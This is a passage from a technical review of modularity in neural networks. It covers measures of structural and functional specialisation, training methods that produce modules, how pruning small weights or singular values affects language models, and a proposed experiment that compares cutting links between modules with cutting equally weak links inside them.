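Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of n neurons each. The modules are recurrent, so each neuron's output returns as an input at the next time step, and the network runs for two to five steps on every example. Inside each module, the neurons are densely connected. Between the modules, a fraction p of the n² possible links exists in each direction, from a single link to all of them.

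In the main experiment, each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If one digit is odd and the other even, the correct answer is the first digit; otherwise it is the second. The networks also learn the reverse rule, to keep the task balanced. The task suits a modular solution because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit, odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measure structural modularity by Q, the share of links inside modules minus the share expected if links were placed at random. The modules have 2n² internal links and 2pn² links between them, so a share of 1/(1 + p) is internal, and chance would put half there. This gives

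Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

For modules of 25 neurons, the size in the main experiment, the formula gives these values.

| Links in each direction | p | Q | Share of all links that run between modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.462 | 3.8% |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.401 | 9.9% |
| 625 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

They measured functional specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a separate network to identify a digit from one module's activity. For ablation, they trained a separate network to identify the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and checked which digit's accuracy fell. For the correlation measure, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and compared the module's activity across examples.

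Each measure gives a module a score for each digit, rescaled so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. If a probe identifies a module's own digit 91 per cent of the time and the other digit 28 per cent of the time, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, because guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The specialisation of the whole network is

F = ½ |F₁ − F₂|,

where F₁ and F₂ are each module's score on the first digit minus its score on the second. F is 1 if each module knows only its own digit. It is 0 if both know both digits, and also if both favour the same digit equally. The ideal one-bit solution would score about 0.89 on the probing measure, since knowing that the other digit is odd narrows it to five possibilities.

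Even networks with Q above 0.4 specialised only weakly on all three measures, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. The rise looks sharp partly because Q changes little once links between modules are sparse. Going from 25 links to one removes 96 per cent of them but raises Q by less than 0.04. The relationship is clearer when specialisation is plotted against the logarithm of p.

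Even so, this is strong evidence against inferring function from structure. At Q = 0.4, only a tenth of the links run between the modules, while in the perceptrons of Filan and colleagues about two thirds of the weight ran between clusters. The modules were divided much more cleanly than the clusters that spectral clustering found in those perceptrons, but this still didn't guarantee distinct functions. This is probably partly because 69 links can carry far more than one bit, and the training doesn't discourage a module from learning the other digit as well.

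The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Q counts links and ignores their weights. The experiment shows that sparse links between modules can matter a great deal, but it doesn't test weak links, because training could make the few remaining links strong.

The three measures also don't show how much the network's own task depends on the links. Accuracy rose with p, as expected from adding weights, and was above chance throughout. But the modules can combine information without any links, because each has its own output and the network's answer comes from whichever module produces the largest value. If the first module's confidence is 4 for an even digit and 2 for an odd one, and the second module's is 3 for an odd digit and 1 for an even one, the correct module answers unless both digits are even. In that case, the answer is still right one time in five, when the two digits are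 the same. With perfect digit recognition, such a network with no links would be right 80 per cent of the time.

### When the modules specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the resources and the architecture. When the two digits were often the same, the modules didn't specialise, since one digit provided much of the information about the other. Modules specialised more when each received letters from a separate set, because learning to read one set helps less with the other.

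The most reliable way to increase specialisation was to limit resources, by giving the modules fewer neurons or fewer links between them. The number of links mattered more when each module received only its own digit, because information about the other digit could arrive only through the links. When both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered more, and the modules specialised, to a lesser degree, once they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

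A shared output layer also gave more specialisation than separate outputs, as did a bottleneck of five neurons before the output. With separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions and so needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman concede that deciding and supplying context are arguably distinct functions, which their measures don't detect. Some apparent failures of specialisation may be cases where modules divide the work this way. A measure based on which module has information about which digit would also miss this division in an ordinary network.

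Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single example. With a fixed picture and many links, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With fresh noise at every step, it kept falling, presumably because each exchange brought new information. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other module's digit. Specialisation changed even though the weights stayed the same, so a module found from the weight graph of such a network has no single degree of specialisation. The effect of a lesion would depend on when it was made.

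### Noise that makes mixing costly

Qian and colleagues changed what training rewards and let the modules form by themselves, instead of fixing the links in advance. Their network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learns four independent functions of four inputs. During training, they add random noise to each neuron's activity h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. At α = 0, the noise is the same for every neuron. At α = 1, the variance is proportional to |h|, as in the Poisson-like firing of real neurons. At α = 2, the standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

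At α = 0, the networks solved the task without forming modules. At α = 1 and α = 2, four eigenvalues of the Laplacian were near 0 and the others were near 1. The largest gap in the spectrum therefore came after the fourth eigenvalue, indicating four modules, the same as the number of functions.

The reason lies in how much error the noise adds. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra squared error is

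σ² Σ w² |h|^α,

summed over the outgoing weights w of the hidden neurons, where σ is the strength of the noise. At α = 0 this is just the usual penalty on squared weights.

A small linear example shows when mixing inputs increases the error. A network with two hidden neurons has to output its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. In the separate solution, each neuron carries one input. In the mixed solution, one neuron carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the outgoing weights undo the mixture. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the extra error in units of σ² is 2 for both solutions at α = 0 and 1 for both at α = 2. At α = 1, it is 1 for the separate solution and 1.41 for the mixed one, because the mixed one has two moderately active neurons instead of one fully active neuron.

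This agrees with the simulations, in which linear networks formed modules with Poisson noise and one active input at a time but did not form them at α = 2. Nonlinear networks did form modules at α = 2, but Qian and colleagues have no exact derivation for that case and rely on an approximation and simulations.

Stronger noise made the modules more distinct but the predictions less accurate. To avoid this, the researchers replaced the noise with a penalty in the training loss, the sum of w²h² over all layers. Modules still formed with ReLU-type neurons, but much less clearly with sigmoid or tanh neurons. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules but left some neurons permanently inactive, and a penalty on squared weights produced none.

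Dropout had a similar effect to multiplicative noise. Turning off a neuron with probability q amounts to adding noise with variance qh², which is the case α = 2. This offers a second explanation for why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable. Lange and colleagues had suggested that dropout produces redundant copies of neurons. It may also penalize mixing unrelated signals, and both effects could occur in the same network.

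One further task required the network to mix two of the four inputs before applying the functions, and another required it to mix two of the outputs afterwards. The networks mixed the inputs in the first layer and the outputs in the last, and kept four separate channels everywhere else. When the mixing was in the first layer, the Laplacian count fell from four modules to three. The mixing rule gives both signals equal weight, so there is no reason to expect weak links where they combine. Spectral clustering would return one larger module there, without showing that two channels meet in it.

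The evidence for the two claimed benefits of modules comes from different networks. To test one of them, robustness, Qian and colleagues added noise to trained networks. Given enough training examples, networks trained with the new penalty had lower error than those trained with a penalty on squared weights, and the advantage appeared at the same time as the modules. Their explanation is that a non-modular network can connect irrelevant inputs to an output as long as their contributions cancel, and noise disrupts the cancellation. But they derived the penalty from the error that noise causes, so it might improve robustness even without modules.

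The modular networks used to test compositional generalisation had their modules built in by hand. Each of the two inputs passed through its own module, and later layers combined the results. The networks learned a two-dimensional bell curve from points where both inputs had the same sign, then were tested on points where the signs were opposite. The modular network was about as accurate on the new points as on the old ones. A fully connected network was much worse, and so was one identical to the modular network except for a fully connected first layer. About two or three modular networks in 20 learned a different function that fitted the training points but not the new ones.

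These networks benefit from having no links in the early layers and dense links in the later ones. The experiment doesn't show that modules produced by the penalty would generalise in the same way. The number of training examples needed to discover such modules also grows exponentially with the number of independent functions.

### Penalising the eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues applied the spectral method to training by adding the low eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the loss. Standard gradient-based training can reduce these eigenvalues because the derivative of each one with respect to each weight is known.

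In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51. Across the 12 clusters, the average share of a cluster's weight leading outside it therefore fell from 59 to 46 per cent. Test accuracy fell from 0.934 to 0.896, so the share of wrong answers rose by more than half, from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent. Filan and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of accuracy from their methods in perceptrons as small.

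Without pruning, the result was worse. Networks trained with the penalty had an n-cut of 8.93, while shuffled copies of the same networks had 8.14, so the trained arrangement of the weights was less modular than a random one. Training can reduce the penalty in ways unrelated to modules. Rescaling the neurons after each training step doesn't rule this out, because a neuron with 256 incoming weights and no bias can still have a sum of absolute weights anywhere between 1.4 and 22.6. Training could shrink the total weight between two layers by concentrating it in a few large links, which would lower the eigenvalue of a layer-depth mode. The shuffled copies would have the same reduction, which might explain why their n-cut was fairly low, but not why it was lower than the originals'.

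Their other method changes only the starting weights. Before training, they divide the neurons into groups and make the weights within groups larger than those between them. This helped dense networks more than convolutional ones. Since training can undo the division, a low n-cut after training shows that some of it survived. Filan and colleagues hope that more clusterable networks will be easier to interpret, but n-cut and accuracy don't measure interpretability.

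Brain-inspired modular training (2023) uses distance instead of eigenvalues. Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave every neuron a position in space and penalised each weight in proportion to the length of its link. Béna and Goodman note that this penalty alone was not enough to produce modules, and that the method also needed to swap the positions of neurons. On small tasks, such as computing a formula, separate parts are visible in a drawing of the trained network, but large networks are harder to judge by eye.

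### Are the modules easier to understand?

The closest test of interpretability comes from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of the paper on cross-cluster modularity discussed above. They reward the network for keeping its squared weights inside modules. To form the modules, they divide each layer into equal blocks of adjacent neurons. They didn't need spectral clustering, because any advantage it gave at the start disappeared during training.

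A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition completely, with no appreciable weight between modules in any of its matrices. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, some modules seemed to handle particular classes. The network failed to recognise deer without one of these modules, and succeeded with that module alone. When GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with the reward, most predictions needed only one or two of its four modules, while many needed three or four in a model fine-tuned without the reward.

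Golechha and colleagues also pruned every connection that a class didn't need, leaving a circuit for that class. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network these circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters than in the modular one. A smaller circuit is less work to analyse, but the reduction may follow from the training method. If four equal modules have no links between them, three quarters of the weights in that layer are zero before any pruning. They treat circuit size as a proxy for interpretability, and didn't compare how well people could explain the two networks.

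The evidence that the modules specialise has since weakened. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, say the retitled version of the paper found that the clusters don't reliably specialise more than those of ordinary networks. They also tested the method with four modules in one hidden layer of an image classifier. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 57.7 per cent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 49.0 per cent with the method and 47.8 per cent without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

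They measured specialisation as the mutual information between an image's class and the module that responds most strongly to it. The maximum is 1.39 for four equally used modules. On ImageNet-100, their own method scored 0.649, with an accuracy of 57.8 per cent, compared with 0.036 for ordinary training and 0.049 for the method of Golechha and colleagues.

Their method does not constrain the weights. Only the module with the strongest response stays active for each image, and the loss rewards clear choices of module for individual images and balanced use of the modules overall. The method does not use class labels to choose a module, yet related classes tended to share one. Functional modules can therefore appear without any penalty on the links between structural modules, although allowing only one module to respond encourages the modules to specialise.

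A lesion test gave less clear-cut results. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to its dominant module, removed the modules one at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on the removed module's classes with the loss on all other classes. The last column is 4 when the classes are spread evenly over the modules.

| Training | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap | Effective number of modules |
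|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Modular weights | 2 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 2.5 |
| Competition | 2 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Modular weights | 3 | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| Competition | 3 | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 4.0 |

The "modules" of the ordinary network are arbitrary blocks of neurons, yet their gap in layer 2 is almost as large as that of the competing modules. Removing the block that responds most to a class will harm that class most, so a gap is informative only where it exceeds the ordinary network's. The modular weights roughly doubled the ordinary network's gap in both layers, but they also concentrated most classes in about two modules, which makes them less useful for studying the parts separately.

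Competing modules can specialise without becoming independent. Rossigneux and Haroun trained some networks with the same competitive loss but left every module active. The modules still came to favour particular classes, but the networks performed much worse when only the preferred module could respond, because the modules had learned to rely on one another.

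## What happens when small weights are deleted

The simplest evidence that weak links don't matter comes from compressing networks. Magnitude pruning saves memory and computing time by setting the weights with the smallest absolute values in a trained network to zero. In a perceptron, these weights are the weakest edges of the weight graph. The share of weights set to zero is the network's sparsity. If the network still works after pruning, the deleted weights seem to have been dispensable.

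The smallest weights make up little of the total, so it is less surprising that pruning succeeds at low sparsity. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 20 per cent make up only about 3 per cent of the total absolute weight. The smallest half make up 20 per cent, and the smallest 70 per cent make up 42 per cent.

The damage also depends on the task. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports that deleting the smallest weights from small image classifiers lowered accuracy much faster in those trained on a hard task than in those trained on an easy one.

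### Small weights and hard tasks

*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar claim about language models. The paper compares easier and harder versions of the same task. Vicuna-7B answered multiple-choice questions with two to four options, or with zero to five worked examples in the prompt, and trivia questions with source passages of different lengths, or with none.

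On the easier versions of the tasks, Yin and colleagues could delete 10 to 15 per cent of the weights with little drop in performance. Deleting 14 per cent did not lower accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but it did when the prompt included none. On some tasks, deleting 10 to 20 per cent caused a large drop in performance. Performance generally fell more on harder versions. This pattern was less consistent with quantisation, which rounds all the weights instead of deleting some.

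Their measure probably exaggerates the trend in the multiple-choice tests, because it divides the loss by the original accuracy without correcting for guessing. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent with two options and 50 per cent with four, and pruning halves its margin over guessing in both cases. The scores fall to 60 and 37.5 per cent, which are relative losses of 14 and 25 per cent. The four-option version looks more fragile even though pruning did the same damage. The problem doesn't affect the trivia questions, where guessing almost never works.

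Yin and colleagues also tested whether further training repairs the loss. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, in four ways:

- They trained all the weights.
- They froze the small weights at their original values and trained the rest.
- They deleted the small weights and kept them at zero during training.
- They deleted the small weights and let them grow back during training.

The first two methods did better than the last two, so regrowing the weights didn't repair the damage. Freezing up to 90 per cent of the weights on simple tasks, or up to 70 per cent on harder ones, didn't reduce performance. The small weights' existing values therefore mattered more than the freedom to adjust them.

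Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible. But fine-tuning on a single task uses far less text than the original training, so the experiment doesn't rule out that longer and broader retraining would restore the lost abilities.

### Pruning results from 2025 and 2026

Newer pruning rules also consider the signals that weights carry. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, describe two common ones. Wanda gives the weight from input j to neuron i the score

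|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the overall size of input j on sample text. A weight of 0.01 on an input of size 100 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. SparseGPT estimates how much each deletion would change the layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with its own gradual method, which prunes in 32 stages and trains a small share of the surviving weights between stages. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 60.2 per cent before pruning.

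| Weights deleted | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Gradual, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33.6% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 33.1% | 32.3% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 38.8% |

Magnitude pruning at 70 per cent reduces the model's test performance to about the same level as Wanda and SparseGPT do at 90 per cent, so the model has probably lost nearly everything these tests measure. The small weights clearly matter in combination. The gradual method shows that a model can lose most of its weights and keep some of its ability, but only if the choice of which weights to delete takes the whole model into account and the remaining weights adapt.

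Retraining repairs much of the damage, though not all. Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Deleting 90 per cent of the weights with Wanda raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6,477. Training all the remaining weights brought it down to 31, and the gradual method to 21. The damage just after pruning is a poor guide to how well a network can recover. In an extreme case from *Small LLMs* (2026), a model had a perplexity of 24,687 just after losing half its parameters, yet retraining on 50 billion tokens made it about as good as models pruned in other ways.

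Large weights aren't always important. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest weights in one type of matrix had no measurable effect in five language models. Zeroing a few weights identified by unusual spikes in activity ruined five other models.

The evidence is less clear on whether hard tasks always suffer first. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning tasks hold up well even at 50 per cent pruning, and better than language modelling does. But *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model scored zero on a mathematics test after SparseGPT deleted 40 per cent of its weights using general web text as the sample. Using the model's own reasoning as the sample preserved much more accuracy.

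Even a large drop in accuracy can be misleading. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave pruned reasoning models mathematics problems that the unpruned models had solved. The table shows the results for one 7-billion-parameter model.

| Weights deleted | Correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

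Nearly all the additional failures were answers that never ended. With 60 per cent of the weights deleted, 41 per cent of the unfinished answers already contained the correct result, but the model kept going, often repeating itself. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives models several attempts at each problem and finds that removing whole components can preserve or widen the range of problems they solve at least once. Worse performance on a complex task after weak weights are deleted therefore doesn't establish that the network has lost the ability to combine information.

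### A pruning rule derived from the Laplacian

One pruning rule comes directly from the mathematics of eigenmodes. Spectral sparsification thins out a graph while keeping its Laplacian eigenvalues nearly the same. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested noise-prune, which adapts this idea to recurrent networks. The experimenter feeds noise into the network, records each neuron's activity x, and keeps a positive link from neuron j to neuron i with probability

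pᵢⱼ = K wᵢⱼ Var(xᵢ − xⱼ).

The constant K sets how many links survive. For negative links, the rule uses the size of the weight and the variance of the sum of the two neurons' activity. If two neurons' activity rises and falls together, other routes probably connect them, so the network needs their direct link less. Noise-prune then divides each surviving weight by its probability of survival, so each link's average weight over many repetitions stays the same.

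In the two-triangle graph, where the cross links have weight 0.01, magnitude pruning that deletes the weakest 60 per cent of the 15 links removes all nine cross links and disconnects the triangles.

If noise spreads through the graph as heat does, the variance of the difference between two nodes, in arbitrary units, is 0.66 when they are in the same triangle and 11.55 when they are in different triangles. To keep six links on average, noise-prune keeps each internal link with probability 0.79 and each cross link with probability 0.14. A cross link therefore has about a sixth of an internal link's chance of survival, although it has only a hundredth of the weight. On average 1.25 cross links survive, with weight 0.072 each, so their expected total weight is still 0.09. In such a small graph, all nine cross links still disappear about one time in four, and the mathematical guarantee requires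 more links than this.

Senthil and Chaudhuri pruned 24 recurrent networks trained on eight tasks, such as holding information in memory, and did not retrain them. Averaged over sparsities from 10 to 80 per cent, noise-prune preserved 86 per cent of the original performance, 17 percentage points more than magnitude pruning.

Most of this advantage doesn't depend on the noise measurements. When the researchers kept links at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, and strengthened the survivors in the same way, the result was less than one point worse than noise-prune. The advantage seems to come mainly from keeping some small weights and strengthening them, so that a few links can replace many. The guarantee about eigenvalues covers only certain symmetric networks, not the trained ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the small weights that survived linked different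 modules.

### Small singular values

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed a different kind of small component. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum,

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Each term in a weight matrix's singular value decomposition measures how well the input matches a pattern vₖ, multiplies the match by the singular value σₖ, and adds that amount of a pattern uₖ to the output. Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero, and rebuilt the matrix.

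In the language model Pythia, removing the largest singular values did the most damage. But in its perceptron-layer matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the values raised perplexity more than removing some groups of mid-sized ones. Staats and colleagues had expected this from random matrix theory, which predicts the singular values of a matrix of random numbers. The trained values departed from that prediction at both ends of the range, which suggests that training had shaped the smallest values as well as the largest.

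They then fine-tuned the language model BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs, but it fell sharply when they removed them after fine-tuning.

Staats and colleagues use this result to reconcile two earlier findings. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned before removing small singular values and found these values essential. Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed them without further fine-tuning and found that performance improved. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. They warn that removing them from a model trained to behave well could undo that training, although they did not test this.

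Another possible explanation for the BERT result is that fine-tuning could compensate for components removed beforehand, but not in the model that lost the same components afterwards. Fine-tuning that model a little more after the removal would help to separate the two explanations.

The result doesn't directly concern weak links, because removing a singular value doesn't delete a link. A layer with two inputs, two outputs and weights 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 has singular values of 1.95 and 0.05. Removing the smaller one changes each weight by less than 0.03 and leaves all four links in place. Conversely, the four-neuron network from the first section has two weak links, but both of its singular values are about 2.

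Singular directions also differ from Laplacian eigenmodes. A singular direction belongs to one weight matrix and depends on the signs of the weights, while an eigenmode covers the whole graph and ignores signs. The two are related when the graph has only one layer of weights. Dividing the absolute value of each weight by the square root of the product of the degrees at its two ends gives a new matrix, and each singular value s of that matrix gives two eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, 1 − s and 1 + s. In the four-neuron network, s is 1 or 0.905, so the eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 1.905 and 2. The low modes used in spectral clustering therefore correspond to the largest singular values of the new matrix, and the smallest singular values correspond to modes in the middle of the spectrum.

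### How a link with little weight can be essential

These pruning studies delete small weights everywhere, whether they lie inside modules or between them. Testing whether links between modules combine what the modules compute requires separating the effect of a link's position from the effect of its strength.

A link with a small share of a network's weight can still be essential to its function. Suppose a network for the halves task has two modules that each read one digit, and it has to give the last digit of the sum of the two digits. The left module sends its digit to the right module over a single link, and the right module gives the answer. If someone cuts the link, accuracy falls to chance, 10 per cent, because one digit alone gives no information about the last digit of the sum.

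This argument holds whatever the link's weight was. The link could make up a millionth of the network's total weight if the next neuron amplified the signal enough, which is possible because scale can be chosen freely in a ReLU network. Both modules would still classify their own digits perfectly after the cut.

How much a cut reduces accuracy also depends on the task. In Béna and Goodman's odd-and-even task, two perfect modules with no links between them could still reach 80 per cent accuracy.

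Magnitude pruning of the digit network would preserve the simple tasks and break the complex one, much as Yin and colleagues found. But hard tasks can also be fragile because they need more precise signals or more steps, each of which can go wrong. The pattern is therefore compatible with the idea that weak links integrate modules, but it isn't specific evidence for it.

### Experiments that cut links between modules

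A few studies have removed links between modules, but none fully separates the effect of a link's position from that of its strength. Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023), in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, come closest. They connected 24 small recurrent networks of 32 neurons each and trained the combined network to classify pictures. In their most accurate version, about half of the pairs of subnetworks were connected. Removing one subnetwork's links to the others did more damage than removing its internal links.

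This comparison favours the outside links in two ways. Training changed only the links between subnetworks and left the internal ones at their random starting values. A typical subnetwork also had about 22,000 outside links, spread across connections to about 11 others, but at most 1,024 internal ones. In another version, where all subnetworks communicated only through a central one and had far fewer outside links, removing either kind of link had similar effects.

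In *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026), a network built from designed clusters performed much worse without the connections between clusters, often worse than a smaller network that had only the initial clusters and no connections. The paper's three deletion experiments tested only connections between clusters, so they don't show whether deleting as many connections inside the clusters would have been just as harmful.

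*Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025), a study of macaque brains, uses a better control. It compares the effect of deleting all the links between two regions with the effect of deleting the same number of links chosen at random. It measures the effect on the correlation between a model of the brain's activity and the animals' behaviour. The control matches the number of deleted links but not their strength.

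*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) builds a graph of a network's features, which can be combinations of neurons, with links that represent how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer. One analysis deletes as many of the smallest links as possible while maintaining a given accuracy. Another measures the extent to which links stay within modules. Combining the two could show whether the links needed to maintain accuracy lie between modules.

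### A matched deletion test

No published study seems to have found modules in a trained network and then compared deleting links between them with deleting equally strong links inside them.

1. Train several networks on pictures of two digits to give three answers: the left digit, the right digit and the last digit of their sum.
2. Fix the scale of every neuron by the same rule, so that "weak" has a consistent meaning. Also multiply each weight by the typical size of the signal it carries, as Wanda does.
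3. Find modules by spectral clustering, and use lesions to check that different modules read the two digits.
4. Pair each chosen link between modules with a link inside a module. The two should join the same two layers and have nearly equal weights and signals.
5. Delete the links between modules in one copy of the network and their partners in another. Add each deleted link's average contribution to the receiving neuron's bias, so that the deletion removes information without shifting the neuron's usual input.
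6. Delete more and more pairs, and measure the accuracy of all three answers each time.
7. Repeat the test after shuffling the neurons between modules within each layer.

The last step extends the comparison with random groups of neurons made in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of the study by Filan and colleagues.

Pairing links between modules with links inside them works best with a few large modules. With ten modules of equal size, possible links between modules outnumber those inside them nine to one, so most links between modules would have no partner. Deleting only the paired links might then not reveal how much links between modules matter, because the remaining ones could carry the same information.

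It is also safer to match links one by one than to match their total weight. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that links between modules through separate neurons should add up logarithmically. With a cutoff c, below which a link counts as absent, one link of weight w is equivalent to two links of weights w₁ and w₂ if

log(w/c) = log(w₁/c) + log(w₂/c).

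If c is 0.001, two links of weight 0.01 are equivalent to one link of weight 0.1, which is five times their sum. This rule describes how strongly two modules constrain each other's parameters, not how links affect accuracy. If something similar holds for accuracy, two sets of links with the same total weight could affect it very differently.

The three accuracies have to be compared with care, since a network that misreads the digits will also get the sum wrong. If it reads the left digit correctly with probability a and the right digit with probability b, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong digits, combining the two readings would give the correct sum with probability

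ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/9.

If the network read each of the two digits correctly 90 per cent of the time, reading errors alone would reduce its accuracy on sums to 81 per cent. A fall to that level would therefore show only that the network reads digits less well. If it still read each digit correctly 98 per cent of the time but got only 40 per cent of the sums right, the deletion would have damaged its ability to combine the digits.

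| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Deleting links between modules harms the sum far more than deleting their partners, the single digits survive, and shuffling the modules removes the difference | Weak links between modules do more of the combining than their weight suggests |
| Both deletions do about the same damage | A link's strength and signal matter, but its position doesn't |
| Deleting links inside modules does more damage | Links between modules matter less than equally weak links elsewhere |
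| Deleting links between modules harms the single digits as much as the sum | The modules depend on each other even to read their own digits |
| Shuffled modules show the same difference as the real ones | The difference comes from something other than the modules, such as imperfect matching |

The test would be harder to run on a language model, because a transformer has no obvious weight graph. The groups of neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B could serve as the modules. Their tests remove or keep whole neurons, so an experimenter would still need a way to block signals between two groups while leaving both intact.
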